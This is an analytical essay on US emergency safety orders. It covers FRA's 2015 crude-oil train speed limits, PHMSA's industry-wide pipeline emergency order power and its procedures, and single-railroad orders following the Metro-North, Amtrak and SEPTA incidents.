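| Train size | 20 tank cars | 20 tank cars in a block, or 35 in total | 20 tank cars in a block, or 35 in total |
| Cars that triggered the 40 mph limit | Older DOT-111s and cars not built to a DOT design | Any DOT-111, including CPC-1232s | Any tank car below the new standard |
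| Limit elsewhere | 50 mph | None | 50 mph |
| Maximum fine, before inflation | None | $105,000 | $75,000, or $175,000 for serious harm |
| How it could end | AAR notice, or a new law or regulation | PHMSA rule takes effect | DOT or Congress repeals it |

The order was narrower than the agreement in one respect, since it did not cover a train with 25 cars of crude oil scattered among other freight. For most other trains, the order made the limit legally binding and extended it to more railroads, cargoes and cars. FRA wrote the order to expire when PHMSA's rule took effect, which happened on July 7, less than 12 weeks after the announcement.

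FRA argued that a slower train does less damage. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so a train at 40 mph has 36 percent less than the same train at 50 mph. FRA also cited a study it had commissioned, which estimated that tank cars were more likely to puncture at higher speeds.

But the 2015 accidents were poor evidence for a 40 mph limit. The trains were going about 24 mph at Dubuque, 33 at Mount Carbon and 23 at Galena, so the order would not have slowed any of them. Heat also tore open more cars than were punctured at Mount Carbon (13 versus two) and Galena (seven versus none). Once a little oil has escaped and caught fire, the fire can tear open neighboring cars however slowly the train was going. FRA acknowledged that trains below 40 mph could still spill and burn, and defended the order as a way to make an accident in a crowded city less severe.

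A lower limit might have prevented more harm. BNSF had recently adopted 35 mph for such trains in large municipal areas. FRA said that limits below 40 mph could delay other traffic, including passenger trains, and create new risks because more trains would stop on main tracks or move in and out of sidings. These effects are plausible, but FRA gave no figures for them.

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Agencies Take Coordinated Actions to Increase the Safe Transportation* (2015), early findings suggested that a broken tank-car wheel might have caused one derailment. FRA only recommended that railroads use their most skilled inspectors and act on smaller signs of wheel damage, perhaps because it had too little evidence to order more. Still, this left a measure that might have prevented a derailment voluntary, while DOT required a speed limit that the largest railroads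 had mostly accepted.

### The rule of May 2015 and the brakes that never came

PHMSA published its rule on high-hazard flammable trains on May 8, 2015, and FRA helped write it. Besides the speed limits and a program for testing oil, the rule required railroads to weigh 27 safety and security factors when choosing routes for these trains. New tank cars for these trains had to meet a stronger design standard, the DOT-117, if they were built after October 1, 2015. Owners had to upgrade or withdraw existing cars in stages between January 2018 and May 2025.

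The 40 mph limit would also matter less as owners replaced or upgraded their cars to meet these deadlines, because it applied only to trains that included a car below the new standard. The 50 mph limit applied whether or not a train included such a car.

The most disputed requirement was for electronically controlled brakes. The signal in conventional air brakes is a change in air pressure that travels from car to car, so the front of a long train starts braking before the rear. An electronic signal reaches every car at once, so the train stops in a shorter distance and its cars run into each other with less force. Trains with 70 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid would have been limited to 30 mph without the system. The deadline was January 2021 for trains with any car carrying liquid in packing group I and May 2023 for the others.

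Labor unions supported the brake requirement, while the AAR lobbied to repeal it, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of Transportation Repeals Controversial Rail Brake Rule* (2017). In the FAST Act, Congress ordered new studies and told DOT to decide within two years whether the brakes were justified. DOT decided in December 2017 that they were not, and PHMSA removed the requirement in September 2018, more than two years before the first deadline.

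In 2015 PHMSA expected that over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent a year, the rule's brake requirements would cost $492 million and produce benefits of $470 million to $1.1 billion. In 2018 it estimated, on the same basis, that the electronic brakes would cost $275 million to $492 million and produce benefits of only $94 million to $198 million. One reason for the change was that the oil boom had faded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also found that DOT's earlier forecasts of traffic, derailments, spills and casualties might have been too high.

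Cost-benefit analysis alone does not explain which parts of the rule survived. In 2015, upgrading existing tank cars looked less worthwhile than the brakes. PHMSA estimated that the upgrade would cost $1.75 billion and produce at most $1.71 billion in benefits, yet the 2018 repeal left it in place. It was also uncertain whether the 40 mph limit would be worth its estimated cost of $180 million, since its estimated benefits ranged from $56 million to $242 million.

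### Whether the emergency orders led to lasting rules

Permanent regulations followed both orders, but Emergency Order 30 probably did little to bring about the permanent speed limit. PHMSA had proposed speed limits in August 2014 and sent its final rule to the White House for review in February 2015, ten weeks before DOT announced the order. FRA used the order to put part of a nearly finished rule into effect early. This is a sensible use of an emergency order, because the agency has already heard the public's comments and knows when the order will end. But it gives no reason to think that an order will lead to a rule nobody has started writing.

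The notification order probably made more difference than the speed limit. By the time PHMSA tried to replace the notices, states had been receiving them for almost a year, and local officials knew what they would lose. PHMSA could leave the order in force while it reconsidered, and Congress could draw on it when writing section 7302. Without the order, the weaker approach of May 2015 might well have lasted.

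By contrast, the deadline for electronic brakes was still far off when PHMSA repealed the requirement, so no town lost an existing protection. That may have made the repeal easier, but cost is another explanation, since the brakes were much more expensive than the notices. The tank-car upgrade also survived, even though it was expensive and did not start as an emergency order.

In June 2025 PHMSA (2025) asked the public whether it should repeal or amend any of its hazardous-materials rules. The next month it proposed removing several rail requirements that it considered obsolete or burdensome, but the speed limits and notices were not among them.

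## The power to issue emergency orders to pipeline operators

None of the orders on crude oil applied to pipelines, because DOT's hazardous-cargo power covers only trains, trucks and other vehicles. PHMSA regulates pipelines under a separate law. Before 2016, that law let PHMSA issue a corrective action order, which requires one operator to fix a hazardous pipeline and can take effect before a hearing. PHMSA could also publish advisory bulletins for the whole industry, but operators did not have to follow them. In its first rule on emergency orders for pipelines, PHMSA explained that the law did not let it address a corrective action order to more than one owner or operator, so it had to issue a separate order to each company even when their pipelines shared the same danger.

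Congress filled this gap with section 16 of the Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety (PIPES) Act, which became law on June 22, 2016. The section lets the Secretary of Transportation issue an emergency order to many pipeline operators at once, a power the Secretary has delegated to PHMSA's Administrator.

### The debate in Congress

When the House debated the bill on June 8, members cited accidents in their own states, according to the Congressional Record (2016). Fred Upton described a 2010 spill that polluted Michigan's Kalamazoo River and cost more than $1 billion to clean up. Frank Pallone recalled a 1994 explosion in Edison, New Jersey, that he said destroyed about 300 homes. Two California members spoke about Aliso Canyon, an underground gas storage field near Los Angeles that leaked for 118 days from October 2015. The leak forced about 7,000 families from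 their homes.

These accidents explain why Congress wanted a pipeline safety law, but they are weaker evidence that PHMSA needed to give orders to the whole industry. The Michigan and New Jersey accidents each involved a single pipeline, and PHMSA could have dealt with each by giving an order to that pipeline's operator. Aliso Canyon is somewhat better evidence, because the country had about 400 underground gas storage facilities and no federal safety standards for them. A fault in one well could have been a sign of similar faults in many others.

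Peter DeFazio, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, gave the best example of a problem that calls for an order to the whole industry, because many operators can use the same defective product. He said that operators had bought defective pipe from China and that there had been an incident, but PHMSA could not order a nationwide inspection or make operators remove the pipe. It could offer only "voluntary guidance". DeFazio did not say who had made the pipe or how much of it was in use, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger was.

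The Senate's original bill did not include the power, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Pipeline Safety Act of 2016* (2016). Bills from two House committees included it, and it survived the negotiations with the Senate. DeFazio acknowledged a fear that PHMSA would use emergency orders to "end-run the regulatory process", but said the bill contained provisions to prevent that. But one Washington attorney told Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) that the power's use or misuse "depends entirely on the judgment of PHMSA".

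CBO expected PHMSA to issue few orders, because DOT had issued few for hazardous cargo. It also warned that a single order could impose significant costs on companies.

### From finding to order

PHMSA's emergency order procedures are in sections 190.236 and 190.237 of the eCFR's *Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*. As of August 2026, PHMSA had not amended either section since 2019.

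The Administrator must first find that an unsafe condition or practice is an imminent hazard or is causing one. The definition of "imminent hazard" is nearly identical to the one for hazardous cargo. The Administrator may then impose "restrictions, prohibitions, or safety measures", but only as far as necessary to abate the hazard.

The words "safety measures" make this power broader than the railroad one, because PHMSA can order operators to inspect or replace something without having to attach conditions to a ban. But it is narrower in one way, since it covers only pipeline owners and operators. In a case like DeFazio's, PHMSA could order every operator to dig up the bad pipe, but it could not use this power to make the manufacturer recall the pipe or stop selling it. The hazardous-cargo power covers companies that make containers, and it allows recalls.

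Before issuing an order, the Administrator must consider, "as appropriate", how it would affect:

- public health and safety
- the national or regional economy, or national security
- operators' ability to keep supplying their customers reliably

Neither of the older powers comes with such a list. The third item reflects a difference between pipelines and trains. If FRA takes a freight car out of service, its cargo usually arrives late or in another car. If PHMSA shuts a gas pipeline in January, homes may lose their heat and power plants their fuel, so the order could endanger people. An order to run at lower pressure might be safer than an order to shut down. The House energy committee's version of the third item covered only the effect on owners and operators. The final wording is better because a loss of service to customers is a stronger reason for caution than a loss of profit.

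The law gives no formula for weighing these factors, and PHMSA could issue an order that did serious economic harm if it judged the danger to be worse. But it has to explain its reasoning in the order.

PHMSA must also consult federal and state agencies and others who know about pipelines, "as the Administrator determines appropriate". The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents large interstate gas pipelines, read this to mean that PHMSA could choose whom to consult but not whether to consult. In its *Comments of the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America* (2016), INGAA argued that PHMSA should at least talk to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before giving orders to any pipeline that the commission regulates. It also offered to help judge the effect on supply. PHMSA replied that it could decide when consultation was appropriate, given how urgent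 the emergency was, and declined to list anyone it would always consult.

INGAA's reading has some support. Bill Shuster, the chairman of the House transportation committee, told the House that the bill required PHMSA to consult the industry and other regulators before it issued an order. But the final text leaves more to PHMSA's judgment than Shuster's summary did, and a court would probably hesitate to strike down an urgent order because officials had not consulted widely enough. Calling a few operators first would still be sensible in most cases. FRA had to correct its 1996, 2005 and 2013 orders soon after issuing them, once railroads explained the practical problems, and a day of calls might have caught some of those mistakes.

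The order must describe the hazard, who it binds, what they have to do and how they can obtain relief. It must also explain how PHMSA tailored it to the hazard and why the agency's existing powers, the corrective action order and the safety order, are not enough. The safety order is a slower tool for risks at a single facility, and PHMSA can use it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. PHMSA would have difficulty using an emergency order against one company, because it would have to explain why a corrective action order would not be enough.

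The regulation requires PHMSA to explain why its authority under section 60117(l) is insufficient, but that cross-reference is outdated. Congress renumbered the safety-order subsection from (l) to (m) in 2020, according to the U.S. Code, and subsection (l) now covers grants and cooperative agreements. The statute has the correct reference and would prevail.

PHMSA must deliver the order individually to every operator it reasonably expects the order to affect. It can use certified mail, a courier or an electronic message whose receipt the operator acknowledges. It must also publish the order in the *Federal Register* and on its website as soon as practicable. Individual delivery is more reliable than the method DOT used for its February 2014 order on crude oil, which some people learned about from the trade press. It is easier for PHMSA than it would have been for DOT, because pipeline operators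 file annual reports and the agency has their addresses.

### Petitions, hearings and the 30-day rule

An operator that objects to an order can petition PHMSA to modify or end it. Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a deadline for petitions, whereas firms under a hazardous-cargo order have 20 days. Having no deadline makes sense for an order that may require months of work, because an operator that has replaced all its defective pipe by the eighth month can still ask PHMSA to end the order.

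The Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety decides the petition. As with hazardous cargo, the decision is due within 30 days and can be made on paper or after a formal hearing. If the operator wants a hearing, PHMSA has three days to send the case to an administrative law judge at DOT, whose report is due by day 25. That leaves the judge about three weeks to take evidence, hear witnesses and write up the findings. The operator can ask for reconsideration within five days if the judge reported by day 20, or within two days if the report came later.

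In either kind of review, PHMSA has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the order is valid, meaning that it is more likely valid than not. An operator that raises an affirmative defense has to prove it to the same standard. PHMSA has to show that a danger probably exists, but not that an accident will probably happen. For example, if the evidence shows that a batch of pipe probably has a serious weakness, and that pipe with this weakness has a substantial chance of bursting within a year, PHMSA could meet its burden even if most of the pipe would survive the year.

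An order to a whole industry could produce dozens of petitions, so the Associate Administrator may join those that share issues of law or fact, as long as a formal hearing has not begun. He or she can join a petition that requested a hearing with one that did not, and the company that did not request a hearing need not take part in it. According to PHMSA, the 30-day deadline for a decision runs from the first of the joined petitions. If one operator petitions on day 10 of an order and another on day 20, and PHMSA joins the two petitions, the decision is due on day 40. The second operator gets a decision ten days sooner than it would have alone, but has ten fewer days to make its case.

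The order lapses, as it would for hazardous cargo, if PHMSA misses the deadline and the Administrator makes no written finding that the hazard still exists. As written, the statute ends the order for everyone, not just for the operator that petitioned, so a missed deadline on a small company's petition could release every other company from the order. A written finding keeps the order in force, but the review continues, and the Associate Administrator can still modify or terminate the order later.

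After the final decision or a written finding that the hazard continues, the operator can sue in federal district court, which must expedite the case. Filing the suit does not suspend the order. The statute names only the Secretary as able to suspend the order while the case is pending, but it does not clearly bar a judge from granting an injunction.

If nobody petitions, the order stays in force until PHMSA finds in writing that the hazard is over or a court ends the order. The same is true of any part of the order that survives a timely review. But once an order has been in force for more than 365 days, PHMSA must assess whether the hazard still exists. It must then rescind the order if the hazard is over, or start work on a regulation "as soon as practicable" if it is not.

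PHMSA added this check as an extra protection. Congress had not required it, and no commenter on the rule had asked for it. It would have mattered most for FRA's 1996 order on commuter trains, whose operating rules were still in an emergency order ten years later. It would have changed less for the orders on switches, unattended trains and oil-train notices, because the agencies proposed regulations to replace them within about 13 months. The agencies took much longer to finish those regulations, and the 365-day rule sets no deadline for doing so.

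This is a serious weakness given PHMSA's record. In 2016 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce found that PHMSA had not completed 16 of the 42 tasks Congress gave it in a 2011 pipeline law. Congress also wanted the final rule on emergency orders by March 2017, but PHMSA didn't publish it until October 2019. An operator could easily spend several years under an emergency order while PHMSA worked on the replacement.

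### What the trade associations asked for

In October 2016, PHMSA set out its procedures in a temporary rule without taking comments first, because Congress had given it only 60 days. It then received eight comments, seven from companies or trade associations, including the American Gas Association, the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the refiners' group AFPM, and one from an individual. Most supported the rule in general but wanted more protection for operators.

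| Request | PHMSA's answer in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Say that an order may go only as far as necessary to abate the hazard | Accepted |
| Deliver orders to operators individually | Accepted |
| Guarantee a formal hearing to any operator that asks for one | Accepted |
| Place the burden of proof on PHMSA | Accepted, except for affirmative defenses |
| Let operators add new information to a petition | Accepted, if the information is timely and important |
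| Do not treat a violation of the law as sufficient grounds for an order | Partly accepted: PHMSA removed violations from the trigger, but the facts behind one can still support an order |
| Release operators one by one as they fix the problem | PHMSA confirmed that it could, but did not change the text |
| Allow more time to seek reconsideration of a judge's report | Partly accepted: two days instead of one, and five if the report is early |
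| Join petitions only if the operators agree, or only if they want the same procedure | Rejected |
| Specify how PHMSA will consult other agencies | Rejected |
| Send court challenges to the courts of appeals | Rejected, because the statute names the district courts |

The change on formal hearings was probably the most important. Under the temporary rule, PHMSA could refuse a hearing if the petition did not identify any material facts in dispute. AFPM objected that after an accident even the operator involved might not know the facts, and INGAA added that other operators would know still less. The NTSB typically gets the operator it is investigating to agree not to discuss the accident publicly, so an operator in another state could be subject to an order based on an accident it knew about only from the news. In response, PHMSA agreed to send every request for a hearing to a judge.

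INGAA also made the best legal argument for individual delivery, citing *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that newspaper notice was not enough for people whose addresses were known. PHMSA had the operators' addresses, so it had little reason to rely on the *Federal Register* alone.

No safety group appears on PHMSA's list of commenters, and nobody seems to have argued that the procedures would make orders too slow or too weak. That may be why PHMSA made so many changes in the operators' favor. Most of these changes do little to slow or weaken an order because they apply after it is in force, so an operator can have its hearing while it inspects its pipe.

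### Three emergencies that PHMSA had in mind

PHMSA gave three examples of situations that might justify an order, and said there could be others.

A natural disaster such as an earthquake or flood might weaken many pipelines in one region. An imminent hazard should be easy to show, because any of them might fail before a formal proceeding ended. PHMSA could send each operator a separate corrective action order, but a single emergency order would be faster and could treat all operators alike. The main difficulty would be keeping fuel available, since people recovering from a disaster need it.

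PHMSA might instead discover a serious flaw in pipe, other equipment or materials. This is the case DeFazio raised, and it resembles FRA's first emergency order, issued in 1972 on cracked freight cars. PHMSA could define the class of operators by what they had bought, and an operator without the defective product would only have to check its records. The danger might be harder to prove, because some flawed pipe can stay in the ground for decades without failing.

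In the third situation, an accident reveals that a common industry practice is unsafe. This situation most resembles the rail orders on switches and unattended trains, and it is the most open to dispute. A practice may cause an accident at one company because of that company's other failings, as critics could say of MMA at Lac-Mégantic. PHMSA would also know least at the start in this situation. INGAA asked PHMSA to describe the hazard as specifically as possible, so that each operator could tell whether the order applied and how to get released from it. PHMSA expects to rely on preliminary findings that may change as the investigation continues, as it already does in corrective action orders.

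### Whether an order to everyone is a regulation in disguise

An order that tells every operator what to do from now on is much like a regulation, but without the public comment that section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires. If PHMSA could get the same result by declaring an emergency, it might be tempted to do so whenever a regulation was slow or unpopular.

Congress responded with a savings clause, a provision that protects existing law from the effects of a new one. The clause bars anyone from interpreting an emergency order as changing PHMSA's duties under section 553 or as giving it authority to amend the Code of Federal Regulations. INGAA saw this as proof that Congress did not want PHMSA to use emergency orders for broader policy goals, and asked the agency to repeat the clause in its regulation. PHMSA thought that was unnecessary because the clause applied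 anyway, but it agreed that an emergency order was not a substitute for rulemaking.

The clause is unclear, but the more sensible reading is that an order can bind the industry for as long as the hazard lasts but cannot permanently change the rules. To keep its instructions in force after that, PHMSA has to propose a regulation like any other. The 365-day rule fits this reading, though it allows a long overlap. On a strict reading, an order that amounts to a regulation would still need public comment first, but that would defeat the purpose of section 16, which lets PHMSA bind operators "without prior notice or an opportunity for a hearing".

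The objection also overstates how much the new power changed. Section 553 already lets an agency issue a regulation without prior comment if it has "good cause", for example because the delay would do real harm. The pipeline safety law has a similar exception, and PHMSA relied on both when it issued its temporary procedures in 2016. It could presumably have used them earlier to deal with a batch of dangerous pipe. Congress therefore filled a narrower gap than DeFazio suggested. An emergency order also gives operators some protections that a good-cause regulation would not, including a formal hearing and a decision within 30 days.

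The Constitution is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because it treats decisions about everyone differently from decisions about a few people. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged property owners for paving a nearby street. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing where they could argue against their share and, if necessary, offer evidence. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. One owner demanded a hearing and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that giving everyone a direct voice is impractical when a rule applies to more than a few people. *Londoner* was different because the city had assessed a small number of people on individual grounds.

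An industry-wide pipeline order can raise both general and individual questions. Whether a type of pipe is dangerous is a general question, like the value of property across Denver, and *Bi-Metallic* suggests that the Constitution does not entitle each operator to a hearing on that question. Whether a particular company still has any of that pipe, or runs it at a pressure low enough to be safe, is an individual question like those in *Londoner*. PHMSA's procedures offer a formal hearing on both, so they probably give operators more than the Constitution requires. The hearing comes after the order, but the Supreme Court accepted that for coal mines in *Hodel* when quick action was necessary for safety.

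The number of companies an order affects also matters. FRA's 1972 order on freight cars applied to "any railroad", though Penn Central had nearly all the cars. If PHMSA wrote an order for all operators using a product that only two companies had bought, a court might well see it as closer to *Londoner*, whatever PHMSA called it.

I think the objection is strongest on behalf of people who do not own pipelines. Only an operator bound by an emergency order can petition for its review. A town that depends on the gas, or a family that lives above the pipe and thinks the order is too weak, may have to wait to comment until PHMSA proposes a regulation, which could be more than a year later.

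### Whether PHMSA has used the power

PHMSA does not appear to have issued an emergency order to pipeline operators. In its 2019 rule, issued three years after it received the power, PHMSA discussed hypothetical orders at length but cited no real one. Congress amended the same section of the law in 2020 without changing the procedures for emergency orders. The regulation still contained the outdated reference to subsection (l) in August 2026, though a lawyer drafting an order would probably have noticed it.

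This is fairly good evidence for the first three years but weaker evidence for the period since, because statutes and regulations don't normally record orders. But PHMSA would have had to publish any order in the *Federal Register* and send it to every affected operator, so the industry could hardly have missed one.

The simplest explanation is that no suitable emergency has occurred. Many pipeline dangers depend on the age, location and condition of a particular line, and PHMSA can address those with a corrective action order. Ten years without an industry-wide order would not be very unusual, since FRA, which had been using its power since the 1970s, issued its orders on commuter trains and switches nine years apart.

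The requirements attached to an emergency order may also have deterred PHMSA. The agency has to weigh the order's effect on the economy and energy supply, explain why its other tools are inadequate, and prepare to defend the order before a judge within weeks. After a year, it may also have to start a regulation. An advisory bulletin has none of these requirements. They would not stop PHMSA from issuing an order in an obvious emergency, but they could discourage it when the need is less clear.

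The power may work without being used, if operators are more likely to follow an advisory when they know that an order could come next. There is no direct evidence of this, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from operators wanting to avoid accidents. Secretary Foxx said of the new power, "We hope we never have to use it," in PHMSA's October 2016 press release announcing its temporary procedures.

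## Emergency orders against a single railroad or pipeline operator

FRA and PHMSA have both issued urgent orders to individual operators, though PHMSA does not appear to have used its power to issue one to the whole pipeline industry. An order to one firm can be very specific because the agency has to understand only one set of equipment and one management, but it does nothing about other firms with the same weakness. This mattered after a Metro-North train took a curve in New York far too fast and derailed. FRA ordered only Metro-North to change its signals, and 17 months after the derailment, in May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in much the same way in Philadelphia.

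### Emergency Order 29 and Metro-North

Metro-North is a public commuter railroad connecting New York City with its northern suburbs. On the morning of December 1, 2013, one of its trains entered a sharp curve near Spuyten Duyvil station in the Bronx at about 82 mph. The speed limit was 30 mph on the curve and 70 mph on the straight track before it. The locomotive and all seven cars derailed, killing four people and injuring more than 60.

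FRA issued Emergency Order 29 five days later. By then the NTSB had released preliminary data from the train's event recorders, which showed that the brakes came on only about six seconds before the locomotive stopped. Investigators had found no fault in the brakes, track or signals. FRA explained in the Federal Register's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104* (2013) that Metro-North already had automatic train control, which could slow or stop a train if the engineer disobeyed a signal. But Metro-North had not programmed the system to enforce the lower speed limits on curves like this one. The engineer normally worked alone in the cab, so there was no backup if he or she missed the limit.

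The order gave Metro-North until December 10 to list every place on its main tracks where the speed limit for passenger trains fell by more than 20 mph. The railroad then had to plan signal changes that would warn engineers and enforce the lower limit at each place. The plan, which needed target dates and FRA's approval, was due by December 31, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Railroad Administration Issues Emergency Order to Metro-North Railroad on Speed Restrictions* (2013).

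Until the signals were ready, a second qualified employee had to be in the control compartment whenever a train passed one of these places. That person had to know the route and its signals, be trained to apply the emergency brake, and be in position well before the speed limit dropped. If the compartment was too small for two people, the second could stand just outside, in constant communication with the engineer.

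The staffing rule also helped FRA legally, because an order to reprogram signals is not obviously one of the "restrictions and prohibitions" that the railroad statute allows. With the staffing rule, the order in effect prohibited Metro-North from running trains through these places with one person at the controls until it changed the signals.

FRA cited three other accidents on Metro-North's tracks that year to support the order. In May, a passenger train derailed at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and another train hit it, sending more than 50 people to hospitals. Investigators found broken bars at a rail joint. Eleven days later, a train killed a track worker in West Haven after a trainee traffic controller apparently removed the electronic block that protected the work area. In July, ten cars of a CSX freight train derailed near Spuyten Duyvil. FRA suspected that poor compliance with federal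 and company rules had contributed to the accidents, although it acknowledged that their specific causes might differ.

These accidents were good reasons to look closely at Metro-North's management, but much weaker evidence that its trains were likely to speed, because none of the three seems to have involved excessive speed. FRA's formal finding of an emergency relied on the December derailment and the missing speed protection, which other railroads might also lack. FRA wrote that "other railroads" had already programmed their systems to enforce such speed limits, but it did not identify them or estimate how many railroads had not.

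Within two days, Metro-North's parent agency announced immediate safety improvements at critical curves and movable bridges, according to Progressive Railroading's *Metro-North receives emergency order from FRA, takes new safety-enhancing actions* (2013). New York's governor had demanded changes in a letter sent the same day as the order, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to FRA. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Industry Response to Safety Advisories FRA-2013-08 and FRA-2015-03* (2016) later confirmed that Metro-North met all of the order's requirements on time.

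FRA also examined problems the order did not address. In early 2014 it sent 14 teams, with more than 60 experts, to spend 60 days assessing Metro-North's track maintenance, training, work schedules and safety culture. It could hardly have done this at every passenger railroad at once.

### What FRA advised other railroads in 2013

On December 10, four days after the order, FRA signed a safety advisory for the rest of the industry, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Operational Tests and Inspections for Compliance With Maximum Authorized Train Speeds* (2013). It recommended that railroads:

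- discuss the derailment with their operating employees
- cover speed limits in training and safety briefings
- remind employees that federal rules prohibit exceeding a limit by 10 mph or more
- review their data from tests of employees' compliance, and consider testing more often if they found speeding
- reinforce communication between crew members in the locomotive

FRA used the 20 mph threshold again here, but only to suggest where railroads should test their employees. It did not recommend that railroads survey curves, change signals or add a second person to the cab.

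The advisory was therefore voluntary and recommended much less than the order required. A railroad could have followed every recommendation and still had a curve where one distracted engineer could derail a train. FRA noted in the advisory that the industry had a good recent record on speeding, which may explain why the agency asked for so little. But the Metro-North accident had shown that a good record offered limited reassurance, because a single mistake at the wrong curve could kill people.

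### Emergency Order 31 and Amtrak

On the evening of May 12, 2015, Amtrak Train 188 was traveling from Washington to New York with 250 passengers. At Frankford Junction in Philadelphia, the speed limit dropped from 80 mph to 50 mph for a curve. The engineer applied the emergency brakes at about 106 mph, and the train derailed at about 102 mph. Eight people died and more than 200 were injured. The NTSB concluded a year later that the engineer had accelerated after losing track of where the train was, probably because of an emergency involving another train.

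Amtrak's signals had the same gap as Metro-North's, but only in one direction. According to *FRA Emergency Order No. 31, Notice No. 1* (2015), the automatic system enforced the speed limit at this curve for southbound trains but not northbound, so Amtrak was already using the necessary technology on the same curve.

On the Saturday after the accident, FRA gave Amtrak instructions that it formalized on May 21 in Emergency Order 31, according to a press release reproduced by SMART Union. Amtrak had to enforce the northbound speed limit at Frankford Junction immediately. It had five days to list the other curves where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph on its Northeast Corridor, the main line between Washington and Boston. It had 20 days to submit a plan for those curves, and FRA then had 15 days to review it. Within 30 days, Amtrak had to begin installing more speed limit signs.

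Amtrak had already met the first requirement by changing the signals at Frankford Junction before it resumed service on May 18, six days after the accident. It had also promised to make similar changes elsewhere, carry out more speed checks and hold listening sessions with employees. FRA praised its efforts but still considered "immediate enforceable action" necessary. The order allowed FRA to fine Amtrak up to $105,000 for a violation if it did not keep its promises.

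A 2008 law required passenger railroads to install a more advanced system, positive train control, by the end of 2015. Positive train control can stop a train before it speeds, hits another train or runs through a wrongly set switch. FRA's order did not apply where this system was already in use. If changing the old signals would delay the new system, Amtrak could instead propose another safeguard, such as having a second employee radio the engineer before each curve and apply the emergency brake if necessary.

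The order was addressed to Amtrak, but it also affected several commuter railroads that share the Northeast Corridor. If their trains ran at the same maximum speeds as Amtrak's on an affected curve, Amtrak's new signals had to enforce the limit for them too. Any alternative procedure Amtrak adopted at a curve would also apply to their passenger trains. The commuter railroads could apply for special approval of an equally safe method. An order against a single firm can therefore affect other firms that use its tracks.

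### Whether a broader order in 2013 would have prevented the second derailment

An industry-wide version of Emergency Order 29 would very probably have prevented the Philadelphia derailment. The northbound limit at Frankford Junction fell by 30 mph, so the curve would have been on Amtrak's list. Amtrak would have had to place a second person in the cab or enforce the limit automatically. The two accidents were 17 months apart, and Amtrak took less than a week to change the signals at this curve in 2015.

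The result is uncertain because it would have depended on the details. If FRA had exempted track that was due to get positive train control by 2015, Amtrak might have left the old signals unchanged. If Amtrak had relied on a second employee, the emergency that distracted the engineer might have distracted that person too, though two people would still have been more likely than one to notice the train accelerating toward a sharp curve.

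Even without an emergency order, FRA would have had a good chance of preventing the accident if its 2013 advisory had recommended a survey of curves and changes to signals. Amtrak might well have agreed, since it already enforced the southbound limit and was working hard on positive train control. Part of the problem was that FRA did not bind the other railroads, but it also did not suggest the most useful measure to them.

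I think the evidence in 2013 would have justified an order binding all railroads, at least one requiring them to find the dangerous curves and put a second person in the cab. The evidence was thinner than for the 2005 order on switches, which followed nine accidents on eight railroads in one year. But four months before the Metro-North derailment, FRA had issued Emergency Order 28 to hundreds of railroads, prompted by a single runaway train in Canada. For curves, FRA had a fatal accident in the United States, a known gap in the protection and a safeguard that some railroads already used.

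The case for an emergency order was clearly stronger after Philadelphia, because fatal derailments on two railroads now had the same immediate cause and the same missing safeguard. In 1996, two crashes on different railroads had been enough for FRA to issue Emergency Order 20. In June 2015, FRA instead issued a second safety advisory, which Secretary Foxx called "smart and targeted", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

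This advisory had much better content than the one in 2013. FRA recommended that all passenger railroads, and the railroads whose tracks they used, look for curves and bridges where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph. Railroads with suitable signal systems should program them to enforce the limits. The others should put a second qualified person in the cab or have the engineer stay in constant contact with another crew member elsewhere on the train. FRA also recommended more signs.

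Differences in railroads' equipment complicated a binding order, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) could have written one that allowed for them. Only about half of the 30 passenger operations that FRA listed in 2016 had automatic train control or a similar system that could stop a train. FRA's advisory recommended a different safeguard for railroads without such a system, and an order could have included the same alternative.

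FRA may also have expected positive train control to solve the problem by the end of the year. It acknowledged in the advisory that some railroads were worried about meeting the deadline, and Congress later extended it. In December 2015 Congress addressed curves directly in the FAST Act, whose section on "Speed Limit Action Plans" required passenger railroads to survey their systems and plan how to enforce lower limits. The test that FRA had first applied to Metro-North became a legal duty for the whole industry only after a second fatal derailment.

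### The 2025 order on SEPTA's railcars

FRA had a better reason to single out the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs commuter trains around Philadelphia. SEPTA operated about 225 Silverliner IVs, electric passenger cars with their own motors, which it acquired from General Electric between 1974 and 1976. In 2025, these cars had five fires or overheating incidents, all of which forced passengers to evacuate.

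| Date in 2025 | Car | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | 132 | Fire destroyed the car, and about 325 passengers had to climb down onto the track bed |
| June 3 | 442 | A brake component overheated and a nearby air duct gave off smoke |
| July 22 | 114 | Fire destroyed the car and injured a crew member and a firefighter |
| September 23 | 442 | The car overheated again |
| September 25 | 396 | A motor caught fire |

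FRA first tried cooperation. It met with SEPTA and the NTSB on August 8 and asked SEPTA for a plan, which SEPTA submitted two weeks later. SEPTA promised to take cars out of service at the first warning signs, find the causes of the incidents and improve how crews responded. FRA thought the plan identified many of the problems, but two more incidents followed in September.

Both incidents suggested that SEPTA was not keeping its promises. Car 442 overheated a second time because someone had installed the wrong replacement part after the June incident, according to preliminary information in the Federal Register's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation*. On car 396, a motor warning light was visible the day before the fire, but more than one crew failed to report it, and mechanics who inspected the car overnight did not fix the fault. FRA called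 this incident "clearly preventable" and concluded that it could no longer rely on SEPTA's assurances and cooperation alone.

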